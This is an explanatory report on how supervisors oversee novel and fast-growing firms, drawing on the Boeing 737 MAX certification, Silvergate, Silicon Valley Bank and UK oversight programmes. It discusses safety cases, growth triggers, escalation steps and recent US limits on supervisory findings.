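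Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, a flight control program that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and designed it to rely on a single sensor. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US transportation department's inspector general.

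An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. Boeing had scattered the information across several documents. During development, Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds. The inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers said they did not. Part of the problem was therefore poor communication within the FAA.

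In a 2016 Boeing survey that a US House committee published in 2020, 39 percent of the responding engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed a response within about four seconds. Several of the engineers working on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

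In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary considered the delegation system effective and recommended improving it, since the FAA could not do all the work alone. US airlines had also become very safe while the FAA was delegating much of its certification work. This is a good argument for delegating checks on familiar parts, which the FAA can compare with decades of earlier designs, but it is much weaker for a system like MCAS, where the FAA had to rely on Boeing to explain what was new.

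In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who carry out checks on its behalf, and set penalties for manufacturers that interfere with their work. The FAA must also validate a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates checks on critical systems. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against these engineers, but that retaliation was still possible.

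The FAA has also moved towards direct inspection. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that hold the panel in place. FAA head Michael Whitaker later told Congress that the agency had relied too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. The FAA also sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories. In 2019 it had stopped Boeing from approving individual 737 MAX aircraft for delivery. It began handing some of that work back in September 2025, with Boeing and FAA inspectors approving aircraft in alternate weeks.

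### Safety cases

In a safety case, a firm must argue from evidence that its operation is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The approach suits novel firms because it doesn't need a detailed rulebook or a record of past losses, and it makes the people who understand the technology explain it.

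A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A crypto custodian might claim that no single employee can steal customers' assets. Its smaller claims could be that every transfer needs three people's approval, that the software enforces this rule and that nobody can use the backup keys to get round it. The evidence might include the software's design, logs of blocked transfers and the results of a simulated theft. An examiner can check the evidence and look for gaps in the argument, such as whether one employee could change the software that counts the approvals.

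Critics object that firms write safety cases to persuade. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in 2011 and suggested that analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

The loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, supports her concern. It caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had not identified the danger that caused the fire. In his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. They left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. The independent adviser hired by the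 Ministry of Defence failed to challenge their work properly.

A supervisor is probably better off with a written safety case than without one, because it shows outsiders what to attack. Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod one was badly made, but the team behind it included a manufacturer, a customer and an outside adviser, and all three let it through. The supervisor therefore needs to assign someone to find the strongest argument that the firm is wrong, and give them enough access and time to do it.

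### When only the firm's staff understand the technology

The supervisor should probably ask for a safety case first and use it to identify the few claims that matter most. A small permanent team should then follow the firm's work closely enough to notice if one of those claims stops being true. If the work happens mainly on computers, the team needs access to the firm's systems and meetings more than desks in the building. Its members should rotate, but not all at once.

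The firm's engineers will have to run many of the technical tests, because nobody else can. The supervisor should choose the tests, vary their timing, watch some of them and receive the raw results at the same time as management. The engineers should have a legal duty to report serious problems directly to the supervisor, and the firm should need the supervisor's consent to remove them from this role. The supervisor can delegate more of the work as parts of the technology become familiar, but should continue to examine the newest and most dangerous parts itself.

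Outside experts are most useful for repeating the decisive tests and looking for flaws in the safety case. The supervisor should hire them directly and recover the cost from the firm. If it can't find anyone both competent and independent, it could pair an expert who has ties to the industry with an independent one who knows less. If no outsider can check a claim that the firm's safety depends on, the supervisor should treat the claim as unproven and restrict the activity until someone can.

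## Noticing growth and changes of business

A firm can be ordinary when officials license it and become novel later. It may find new customers, add a product that outgrows the original business, or expand until its old controls no longer suit it. Unless a rule or licence condition makes the firm ask permission, supervisors have to notice the change for themselves.

Ordinary examinations are not very good at noticing when a firm grows or changes its business. Examiners usually look for what has changed since the previous examination, and one year's change may seem too small to matter. Their ratings also depend heavily on a firm's current condition, which can look excellent while the firm is growing fast. Both problems arose at Silvergate, a small California lender that became one of the main banks for the US crypto industry.

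### How Silvergate became a crypto bank

Silvergate started in 1988 as an industrial loan company, a type of state-licensed lender. In December 2012 it joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco began supervising it alongside California's regulator. The following year its managers turned to crypto customers, according to *Review of the Supervision of Silvergate Bank* (2023), the public summary of a confidential report by the Fed's inspector general.

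Silvergate gave crypto exchanges and investors ordinary dollar accounts and later added the Silvergate Exchange Network, which let them send each other dollars at any time. Customers were willing to leave money there without earning interest. The Block's *'Crypto bank' Silvergate is gearing up for an IPO* (2018) reported that the share of deposits paying no interest rose from 12.4 percent in December 2013 to 88.2 percent in September 2018, when the bank had 483 crypto customers.

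That is an average rise of about 16 percentage points a year. Suppose examiners had investigated any shift of 20 points since the last annual examination. If the rise had been steady, Silvergate would never have triggered an investigation, even though its total shift since December 2013 would have passed 20 points in about 15 months. The real rise was probably less even, but supervisors can avoid missing gradual changes by keeping a description of the business they licensed and comparing the firm with it at each examination.

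Silvergate's total assets were still under $1 billion in 2017, but by the end of 2021 they exceeded $16 billion. Silvergate gave these figures for its crypto business in its annual report for 2021:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto customers at year-end | 804 | 969 | 1,381 |
| Their deposits at year-end | $1.2 billion | $5.0 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Transfers on the network during the year | $32.7 billion | $135.7 billion | $787.4 billion |

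An examiner who only counted Silvergate's customers would have seen a 21 percent increase in 2020, while those customers' deposits quadrupled. Deposits were also concentrated. According to Silvergate's *Form 8-K* (2022), the ten largest depositors held 45 percent of all deposits at the end of 2021, and nearly all of that money came from crypto businesses.

The usual measures of Silvergate's health improved in 2021. Its profit tripled, and its total risk-based capital ratio rose from 23.5 to 55.6 percent as it raised $1.3 billion from investors. But capital absorbs losses, and the greater danger was that many customers would withdraw their money at once. Silvergate classed $11.7 billion of its deposits as the most volatile kind, invested them mainly in adjustable-rate securities and deposits at other banks, and expected to borrow if withdrawals rose.

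### Why nobody required an application

Regulation H requires a state bank in the Federal Reserve System to get the Fed's permission before changing the "general character of its business". The Federal Reserve Board's *Guidance Regarding Significant Changes in the General Character* (2002) instructed supervisors to check for such changes at least once a year.

The Fed considered making Silvergate apply but decided against it. Officials reasoned that the bank's work for crypto companies, taking their cash deposits and lending to them, was traditional banking. In a letter to the FDIC, Silvergate (2021) likewise described what it offered crypto exchanges and investors as "traditional banking services".

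The 2002 guidance gave two examples of a change in a bank's general character: becoming an internet-only bank and concentrating solely on subprime lending. The test can't have been whether the activity was traditional, because an internet bank still takes deposits and a subprime lender still makes loans. The Federal Reserve OIG similarly concluded that the Fed's narrow interpretation appeared to contradict its own guidance, which expected supervisors to assess the risks of a new strategy. The narrow interpretation does have some merit, since banks gain and lose customers all the time, and requiring approval for every shift would in effect let officials choose a bank's customers.

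An application would have made someone write down the risks of taking most deposits from one industry. The Fed could also have attached conditions, such as a limit on deposits from crypto companies. It might still have approved the change without conditions, since the same officials considered the business traditional.

As of 2002, other federal agencies required new banks to give notice or get approval before departing from their business plans, but only for the first three years. The OCC's non-objection clauses for crypto trust banks work in much the same way. For Silvergate, a three-year limit starting when it joined the Federal Reserve System would have expired in December 2015, before most of its growth. Regulation H has no such time limit, so it is better suited to gradual change, but officials must decide when many small steps add up to a new business.

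A numerical test would make that decision harder to avoid. For example, a bank might have to apply when one industry first supplies more than a quarter of its deposits or revenue. The figure would be arbitrary, and some harmless changes would require an application. A farm bank that had always depended on farmers would not have to apply, because its business would not have changed.

### Missing guidance and a late change of team

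Fed examiners also had little guidance on the risks Silvergate was taking. Their instructions covered depositors who might leave for a better interest rate, but not deposits that were uninsured, paid no interest or came mostly from one industry. By that measure, Silvergate's customers may even have looked loyal, because they weren't earning any interest.

There was also no guidance on how to supervise a rapidly growing bank or judge whether its controls had kept up. Silvergate's controls had not kept up. The inspector general found that its board and senior managers were ineffective and that family ties among its leaders had undermined risk management. Some interviewees said that supervisors had been held back by too few resources, but the inspector general thought examiners should still have acted sooner and more firmly.

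The Fed has separate teams for community banks and for regional banks, which have more than $10 billion in assets. Silvergate had $12.8 billion by the end of September 2021, but the regional team did not take over its supervision until January 2022. That team had about ten months with the bank before its customers began to leave in large numbers.

The inspector general thought the Fed could have assigned the regional team earlier. The Fed could start forming the next team when a bank's current growth would take it past the threshold within a year. Silvergate had $5.6 billion in assets at the end of 2020 and needed to grow by 79 percent to reach $10 billion, which was plausible because its crypto deposits had just quadrupled. If growth then slowed, the Fed would have wasted some preparation time. After Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the inspector general also suggested that the old and new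 teams carry out some reviews together before a bank moves between them.

### The run and the liquidation

The crypto exchange FTX, one of Silvergate's customers, collapsed in November 2022. Saini reported for Reuters that crypto customers' deposits at Silvergate fell from $11.9 billion at the end of September to $3.8 billion at the end of December, a 68 percent drop. The bank also laid off about 200 people, or 40 percent of its staff (Fortune, 2023).

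On 1 March 2023 Silvergate's parent company announced that its annual report would be late and that it was evaluating whether it could stay in business. More depositors left, and on 7 March the bank's board voted to liquidate it voluntarily. The bank was already closing down when the Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2023), issued jointly with California on 23 May, barred it from starting any new line of business without prior approval.

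Silvergate had repaid all its depositors by July 2024, when the Federal Reserve Board (2024) ended the order. The case is therefore evidence that supervisors can miss a change of business, but weaker evidence that missing one always leads to a costly failure. Silvergate had kept much of its money in assets it could sell or withdraw. A bank with the same depositors but more long-term loans might not have been able to repay everyone.

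The inspector general made 12 recommendations, and the Fed accepted them all. Eight were still open on 31 March 2026, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). They included clearer guidance on when a bank must apply, earlier assignment of the regional team and guidance on rapid growth. The two on concentrated and volatile deposits were no longer listed as open. The Fed has been slow to complete the remaining eight, but the Federal Reserve OIG's *Open Recommendations Made to the Board of Governors* (2025) shows that it had reported starting work on all of them by September 2025.

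The delay matters more now because more banks may change their business while the test for reapplying is still unclear. The Fed has withdrawn a 2023 policy that limited what the state banks it supervises could do, and has created a way for them to take up some innovative activities (Community Banking Connections' *DC Updates*).

### Growth triggers

A growth trigger requires a firm or its supervisor to act when growth passes a set rate. The FDIC once proposed that banks give 30 days' notice before growing by more than 9 percent in any three months, so that it could discourage imprudent loans before they were made. A bank that grew that fast without giving notice would have had to report it within seven days, according to the FDIC's announcement. In the final rule, the FDIC narrowed the kinds of growth covered, dropped the seven-day report, and let banks give notice by ticking a box on their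 regular returns.

Growth of 9 percent a quarter is about 41 percent a year. Silvergate's assets grew by 25 percent in the last quarter of 2021, so it would easily have passed the limit. But a bank can only give notice of growth it expects, and Silvergate's growth depended on how much money its customers kept there. Its growth was also public every quarter, so examiners needed instructions on how to respond to it more than they needed another notice.

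The most useful response is probably to examine the firm earlier. The table compares examining a firm every 18 months with examining it once it has grown by 50 percent since its last examination, assuming steady growth.

| Growth per year | Size after 18 months, compared with the last visit | Months until the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 times | 51 |
| 50% | 1.84 times | 12 |
| 100% | 2.83 times | 7 |
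| 187% (Silvergate's assets in 2021) | 4.85 times | 5 |

If a firm that doubles every year had $1 billion in assets at the last visit, examiners on a fixed 18-month schedule would return when it had $2.8 billion (2^1.5 ≈ 2.83). With the trigger, they would return after seven months, when it had $1.5 billion and bad habits had had less time to spread.

The growth trigger would be a poor replacement for scheduled examinations, though. Under the trigger alone, a firm growing by 10 percent a year would go more than four years without an examination. Supervisors should therefore examine a firm when it reaches the trigger or its scheduled date, whichever comes first. Scheduled examinations also make it easier to plan staff time, whereas several firms may reach the trigger together during a boom.

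A firm can also change its business without growing much. Silvergate had less than $1 billion in assets in 2017, four years after it turned to crypto, so a trigger based on size alone could have missed the early stages of the change. Supervisors also need a trigger for changes in the mix of customers, funding and products. The right measure depends on how the firm could do harm. For an AI developer, it may be what its models can do.

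### The cost of false alarms

Most fast-growing firms don't fail. The typical new bank in Lee and Yom's study more than doubled in its first year, but only 133 of the 1,042 failed. If doubling had set off an alarm at half the banks, there would have been 521 alarms. Even if those had included all 133 failures, the other 388 alarms, nearly three-quarters of the total, would have been false, because those banks survived or merged.

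If every alarm led to a full examination of 500 hours (an invented figure), the false alarms would take up 194,000 hours, or about 97 years of one examiner's work. Some of that time would be useful, because some of the surviving banks would have had problems worth fixing. But examiners would have less time for slow-growing banks and might stop taking the alarms seriously.

Officials can save time by first doing a short review from the office of each of the 521 banks that set off an alarm. At 20 hours each, these reviews would take 10,420 hours. Fully examining the most worrying quarter, 130 banks, would take another 65,000, for a total of about 75,000 hours. Fully examining all 521 would take 260,500. The short review would probably clear some banks that later failed, so officials should check for warning signs besides the growth rate, such as the construction lending and unstable funding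 that Lee and Yom found.

The FDIC already reviews some banks between examinations without visiting them. Its inspector general reported that these reviews identified highly rated banks with emerging concerns such as rapid growth (FDIC OIG, 2022). Officials know less about which warning signs matter at a novel firm, so they should probably clear fewer of these firms without a visit.

Triggers can also change how firms behave. Some may hold back useful growth to avoid an examination, and others may stay just below the limit, as banks once did by offering credit lines that lasted just under a year. A supervisor can make this harder by checking growth over several periods.

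### Growth caps

A growth cap stops a firm from expanding until it has fixed a problem or shown that its controls work. In February 2018 the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025. A cap gives managers a strong reason to fix problems, because the firm loses business every month they delay.

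Officials can also write a cap on growth into a novel firm's licence before anything has gone wrong. The UK does this for some new banks, but Monzo's problems with financial crime came after regulators removed its cap completely. Raising the cap in steps, and testing the bank's controls before each increase, would have kept some pressure on the bank as it grew.

The cap has to suit the business. Silvergate's customers kept more money in their accounts over weekends, when they could still use its network, so the bank might have broken a strict daily limit every Saturday. A limit on the monthly average would have worked better. A cap on total size would also have let the bank replace ordinary depositors with crypto companies. Only a limit on the share of deposits from one industry would have prevented that.

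### The UK's extra oversight of growing firms

The FCA gives some new and fast-growing firms closer supervision through a function called Early and High Growth Oversight. It launched the function on 26 April 2022 after a pilot with 32 newly authorised firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Early and High Growth Oversight* (2022). The FCA's *Raising standards in new firms and financial promotions* explains that a young firm can grow so quickly that a problem soon affects many customers.

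The pilot found that some firms made basic mistakes, describing their products as "FCA approved" or advertising services they had no permission to offer (Financial Planning Today's *FCA ups financial promotion supervision for new firms*). These mistakes were worth catching early because a similar confusion about what authorisation meant had misled London Capital & Finance's customers.

The FCA's early and high growth oversight function covers up to 300 firms, which the FCA chooses itself (FCA's *Early and High Growth Oversight*). That is about one in 200 of the 59,000 firms it oversaw in 2019, so the choice matters a great deal.

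Between July 2025 and March 2026 the FCA tested a way of finding fast-growing firms sooner. It looked for changes in revenue, spending, staff numbers, permissions and control, then worked with 15 firms in asset management, wealth management and payments. The FCA's *High-growth firms* (2026) gives the results. At some firms, the customers or business model had changed but the policies and controls had not. Some relied heavily on a few people, and some had outdated or impractical plans for closing down. Stronger firms had added compliance staff as they grew, and a few had put off new regulated activities until they had improved their existing controls.

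The Fed's inspector general found much the same weaknesses at Silvergate, which suggests that the FCA was checking for the right problems. But the FCA did not publish how many firms had each problem, how many of its growth signals were false alarms, or how the 15 firms compared with similar firms that got no extra attention. It gave each firm feedback, but it is too early to know whether the firms will do better as a result.

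The FCA also has a Scale-up Unit, which gives fast-growing firms tailored help with regulation. Five firms regulated only by the FCA had joined by August 2026 (FCA). Firms may be more open with officials who are trying to help them, and could mention a change of business before it happens. However, officials who have spent months helping a firm grow may find it harder to tell the firm to stop, so someone outside the unit should decide whether the firm's growth has become dangerous.

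## Acting on what examiners find

When examiners find a problem, the supervisor has to decide how hard to press the firm. A gentle warning may change nothing, but a drastic step can do damage, because a bank's customers may rush to withdraw their money if they hear about it. Supervisors therefore usually begin with a mild step and go further if the firm doesn't respond.

### The escalation ladder

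The table lists the main steps US bank supervisors can take, from mildest to most severe. Some of the timings come from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gives the date of each SVB examination.

| Step | What the supervisor needs | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation or supervisory observation | A concern worth raising | Days |
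| Matter requiring attention | A specific weakness that could seriously harm the bank's finances, or a violation of law | About 11 weeks from the start of an examination at SVB |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The same, but more urgent | SVB had 90 days to respond to three of these |
| Rating downgrade | A judgement about the whole bank or one part of its rating | About 11 months at SVB |
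| Memorandum of understanding | Problems serious enough to need a written plan, and the bank's agreement | Unfinished after seven months at SVB |
| Cease-and-desist order | An unsafe or unsound practice, or a violation of law | Quick if the bank consents, possibly years if it fights |
| Restriction on growth, dividends or activities | Grounds for an order, or a licence condition that already allows it | From the date of the order |
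| Closure | Insolvency, inability to pay depositors or another legal ground | One day after the run on SVB |

Unlike an order, a memorandum of understanding isn't enforceable in court. If a bank won't consent to a cease-and-desist order, the agency has to bring formal charges and give the bank a hearing. The OCC notes that an agency can issue a temporary order in the meantime if the practice is likely to cause insolvency or a significant loss of assets before the case ends.

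More severe steps usually need more evidence and agreement from more people. A regional Reserve Bank can change a bank's rating on its own authority, but the Federal Reserve's review of SVB found that regional supervisors usually sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington first. The Board's staff must approve enforcement against a bank with more than $100 billion in assets.

### Silicon Valley Bank

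SVB is one of the best-documented cases of supervisors finding serious problems and acting on them too slowly, although it was an unusual bank rather than a novel firm.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life sciences start-ups and the venture capital funds that invested in them. Its assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. At the end of 2022, 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so most of its customers' money was at risk if the bank failed. SVB had put much of this money into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities that it planned to hold until they matured. These had an average duration of 6.2 years, so they lost roughly 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rose.

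| Date | At the bank | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Assets pass $50 billion | The Fed raises the threshold for its large-bank team from $50 billion to $100 billion |
| 2017–2020 | Assets more than double | Scheduled supervision hours fall by over 40 percent |
| February–March 2021 | SVB moves to the large-bank group | A team of about 20 replaces about eight people |
| May 2021 | | Examiners rate management 2 and liquidity 1, the best score |
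| November 2021 | | The new team issues six findings on liquidity, and Board staff let it delay its first ratings |
| March–April 2022 | SVB starts removing its protection against rising rates, and its chief risk officer leaves | |
| 31 May 2022 | | Supervisors issue three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | SVB fails its own liquidity stress test | Supervisors call the 30-day shortfall "operational" |
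| 17 August 2022 | | Supervisors downgrade SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | | Supervisors issue a finding on SVB's interest rate models |
| December 2022 | SVB finds a new chief risk officer | |
| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on securities and a plan to raise capital | |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw over $40 billion | |
| 10 March 2023 | Customers ask for another $100 billion | California closes the bank |

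Depositors withdrew about a quarter of SVB's deposits on 9 March 2023. Washington Mutual, a much larger bank that failed in 2008, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. SVB had 31 open safety findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing the draft memorandum of understanding, which is dated 10 March.

Delay made the problem much more expensive to fix. At the end of 2021, SVB's securities were worth about $1.6 billion less than it had paid for them, and a year later they were worth $17.7 billion less. Reducing the risk in late 2021 would have cost the bank some income, but by late 2022 selling the securities would have wiped out its capital.

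### Risks that supervisors missed

Supervisors did not realise how quickly SVB's depositors might leave. A common measure of stable funding counted large uninsured accounts as reliable, so the bank looked safer than it was, much as Silvergate did. Managers and supervisors seemed to assume that loyalty would keep customers at the bank.

Supervisors also failed to see how dangerous rising interest rates were for SVB. They didn't treat the risk as material until late 2022, so they never examined it thoroughly. The Board had put SVB's parent company on a watch list for high interest rate risk in June 2022, according to the law firm Davis Polk, but the examination team did not focus on the possible losses.

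The two risks were worse together, because SVB could wait for its securities to recover their value only as long as depositors stayed. If they left, it would have to sell at a loss. Supervisors had criticised how SVB managed its liquidity and found its tools for measuring the risk poor, yet in August 2022 they still rated the liquidity itself satisfactory.

### Risks that supervisors saw but did not act on firmly

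In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners identified weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk. They raised these only as advice or spoken observations until November 2022, when they issued a formal finding.

Supervisors also knew that SVB had failed its own stress test in July 2022. The Fed's reviewers concluded that the shortfall broke a liquidity regulation and should have led to an urgent finding. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months while interest rates were rising. Supervisors could have cited this as a separate violation but chose not to because SVB was looking for a replacement.

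The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the same review, argued that the findings of May 2022 could have justified an enforcement action. An order could have limited the bank's risk-taking or required an independent review while SVB repaired its controls. If a supervisor asks only for better controls, the firm remains exposed until those controls are in place.

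Better measures and more expertise might have helped supervisors see the risks they missed, but would have helped less with the risks they already knew about. To act on those, supervisors needed clearer authority and a deadline.

### When the bank changed its models

SVB twice responded to bad results by changing the assumptions behind them. In one case, it had been breaching its own limit on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it began assuming that customers would leave their deposits for longer, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it.

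Suppose a bank has $200 billion in assets with a duration of four years, $180 billion in deposits and $20 billion in capital. If rates rise by two percentage points, the assets lose about $16 billion in value (200 × 4 × 0.02). Cheap deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, but only while customers leave them there. If the deposits have a duration of two years, they offset $7.2 billion of the loss, leaving a loss of $8.8 billion, or 44 percent of capital. If the bank instead assumes a duration of 3.5 years, the calculated offset grows to $12.6 billion and the loss falls to $3.4 billion, or 17 percent.

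SVB had little evidence for its new assumption, because many of its deposits were recent and its customers were unusual. A novel firm will often have the same problem.

The second change came in October 2022, when SVB revised its assumptions about lending commitments and payments during the day. This cut the liquidity it needed by about $13 billion on paper. Its stress test had shown a 30-day shortfall of roughly $18 billion at the end of August, and PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can’t Be Handled at Meetings Speed* reports that an improved version had projected a $35 billion gap in April. Supervisors knew about the new assumptions but planned to assess them in a review in early 2023, and the bank failed before they finished.

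Supervisors can't simply ban such changes, because in their own November 2021 findings they told SVB to improve its stress test assumptions. But they should be suspicious when a firm changes a model just after a bad result and the change makes the result look better. An examiner could require the firm to report results under both the old and the new assumptions, and could rely on the worse one until someone independent has approved the change. The examiner wouldn't need to understand the whole model, so this should also work for a novel firm.

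### The dispute over causes

The Fed's review and the inspector general both blamed SVB's managers and board first. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in its covering letter (Federal Reserve, 2023). It is harder to explain why supervisors were so slow to act.

Barr's review partly blamed weaker rules. After Congress loosened the law in 2018, the Fed reduced its requirements for banks of SVB's size. Under the old rules, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, which would have forced it to act. The current rules also gave growing banks long transition periods, so the Fed would not have stress-tested SVB until 2024.

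The review also blamed a less assertive culture under Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor as the Fed's top banking regulator. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021, for example, they dropped a planned memorandum of understanding on SVB's technology because they thought policymakers would not support it. But the reviewers found no formal policy behind the shift and said its effect on SVB was hard to judge.

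The Federal Reserve OIG put more weight on the poor fit between SVB and its supervision. The regional team had too few hours and too little experience with large, complex banks, and it planned its work with a model that didn't account for SVB's fast growth and concentrated customer base. The Fed then moved SVB to the large-bank team without enough preparation. That team focused on the bank's risk management processes and didn't look closely enough at its losses.

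Davis Polk pointed out that the inspector general did not blame Quarles's approach, and blamed the 2018 law only for lighter supervision while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The firm used this to argue against tightening the rules for larger banks. It also noted that Barr's review was largely a self-assessment by supervisory staff, who might have preferred to blame policy set by their superiors.

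Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr, had similar doubts. In a June 2023 speech published by the Federal Reserve (2023), she complained that one Board member had produced Barr's review and the others had no chance to contribute. She later had the Fed commission a new review from the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences, and announced its initial findings on 18 September 2026 (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main dangers by March 2022. It attributed their delay in acting to a longstanding fear of acting without certainty and to confusion about who could make decisions. It cleared Quarles and the 2018 changes of blame.

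This review has its own problems. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned Starling's independence because of its apparent ties to Quarles. Several former Fed employees refused to take part, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Campbell (2026) reported in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the initial findings mainly assessed three earlier government reviews. Quarles left the supervision post in October 2021, before the worst of the deterioration, but staff may have kept the habits they learned under him.

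The explanations may apply to different periods. Both the Fed's review and the inspector general's attribute SVB's light supervision before 2021 partly to the 2018 changes. After that, a larger supervisory team found serious problems within months, and weaker rules don't explain well why supervisors took so long to act on them. The need for consensus probably explains more of the delay, whether or not Quarles increased that need.

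Tarullo warns against concluding too much from any of these accounts. The purpose of supervision is so vague that people can blame supervisors for almost any bank failure, and a few case studies don't prove that the whole system is broken. He still considers SVB's supervision woefully inadequate. Supervisors were at fault in how they handled the failed stress tests and the missing risk officer, because they knew about both at the time. But it would be unfair to blame them for not predicting a run of that speed, which had no precedent.

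### Discretion and automatic triggers

One way to prevent such delays is to take some of the decision away from supervisors. Under a 1991 US law, they must take prompt corrective action when a bank's capital falls below set levels. The main steps are:

- **Below 8 percent of risk-weighted assets:** the bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth and dividends.
- **Below 6 percent:** supervisors must take stronger measures, such as making the bank raise capital or accept a merger.
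- **Tangible equity of 2 percent of total assets or less:** they must generally place the bank in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days.

Banks must also meet other capital ratios. These triggers let supervisors act without first having to persuade anyone. A bank can't delay action by promising to improve, and supervisors have less reason to fear blame for being too harsh.

But the triggers had no effect at SVB, because its official capital stayed well above the limits. At the end of 2022 the bank had $15.5 billion in equity and $15.2 billion in unrealised losses on the securities it planned to hold to maturity. Subtracting those losses would have left only about $0.3 billion before tax, but the rules didn't require SVB to subtract them. Capital also tends to fall only after bad decisions have turned into recorded losses.

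Thresholds can discourage earlier action. SVB's supervisors were reluctant to apply large-bank standards before the bank crossed the $100 billion threshold, because they thought policymakers didn't want them to. Any law that sets a point at which supervisors must act should therefore state that they may act sooner.

Triggers are especially hard to write for a novel firm. A useful trigger needs a measure that worsens before the harm occurs and that the firm can't easily manipulate, and enough past cases to choose a threshold. A crypto custodian could have excellent capital ratios the day before a thief takes its customers' assets, and too few custodians have failed for anyone to know which number would have predicted the failures.

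Supervisors could instead base a trigger on their own findings. For example, if a firm has not fixed an urgent problem within six months, a restriction could take effect unless a senior official explains in writing why it should not. SVB received its first urgent findings on liquidity in November 2021, so this rule would have forced a decision in May 2022, ten months before the run. The restriction would have to address the firm's particular problem. A growth cap would have done little for SVB, whose deposits were already shrinking by then, but an order to hold more cash or reduce its interest rate risk could have helped. However, examiners might avoid calling a problem urgent so as not to set the six-month deadline.

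### The 2025 and 2026 limits on findings

US agencies have since narrowed what examiners can formally criticise. The Federal Reserve (2025) published new principles for its supervisors on 18 November 2025, and *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) extended them in April 2026. A safety finding now requires "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or significant harm that has already happened. Enforcement over an unsafe practice requires both the probability and the harm to be "abnormal", meaning substantially higher than significant. The OCC and FDIC put similar tests into a binding rule that took effect in November 2026.

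The Fed also told its supervisors to:

- close a finding once the bank has fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the fix lasts
- rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm the fix, unless the auditors are ineffective or haven't checked it
- normally issue only a non-binding observation if the bank found the problem itself and promptly began to fix it
- give the management rating no more weight than the other parts of a bank's overall rating
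- stop horizontal reviews of large banks unless a senior official decides that a particular review is worth the cost

Supporters say examiners had been giving banks too many minor complaints about paperwork. SVB's 31 findings fit this argument, since the bank still didn't deal with the few that mattered most. The OCC and FDIC cite the 2023 failures as a reason to focus on material financial risks. The new Fed test would have covered SVB's largest problem. It treats a loss as significant if it would leave a bank less than well capitalised with its assets valued at market prices, as SVB's losses clearly would have by the end of 2022. Findings must now be specific enough for a typical bank employee to understand what is wrong and what would fix it.

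Critics told the OCC and FDIC that poor policies and controls are often early signs of financial trouble, and that waiting until harm is likely may be too late. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience. SVB is a counterexample, because its supervisors criticised its stress testing and backup funding plans 16 months before it failed. Those findings might have passed the new test, but the examiners would first have had to show how much financial harm could follow.

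The change to ratings could also have delayed action at SVB. When supervisors lowered its overall rating to 3 in August 2022, only the management component was rated 3, and the other five were rated 2. That downgrade would be harder to justify today. Davis Wright Tremaine judges in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that, on balance, the new principles favour the banks.

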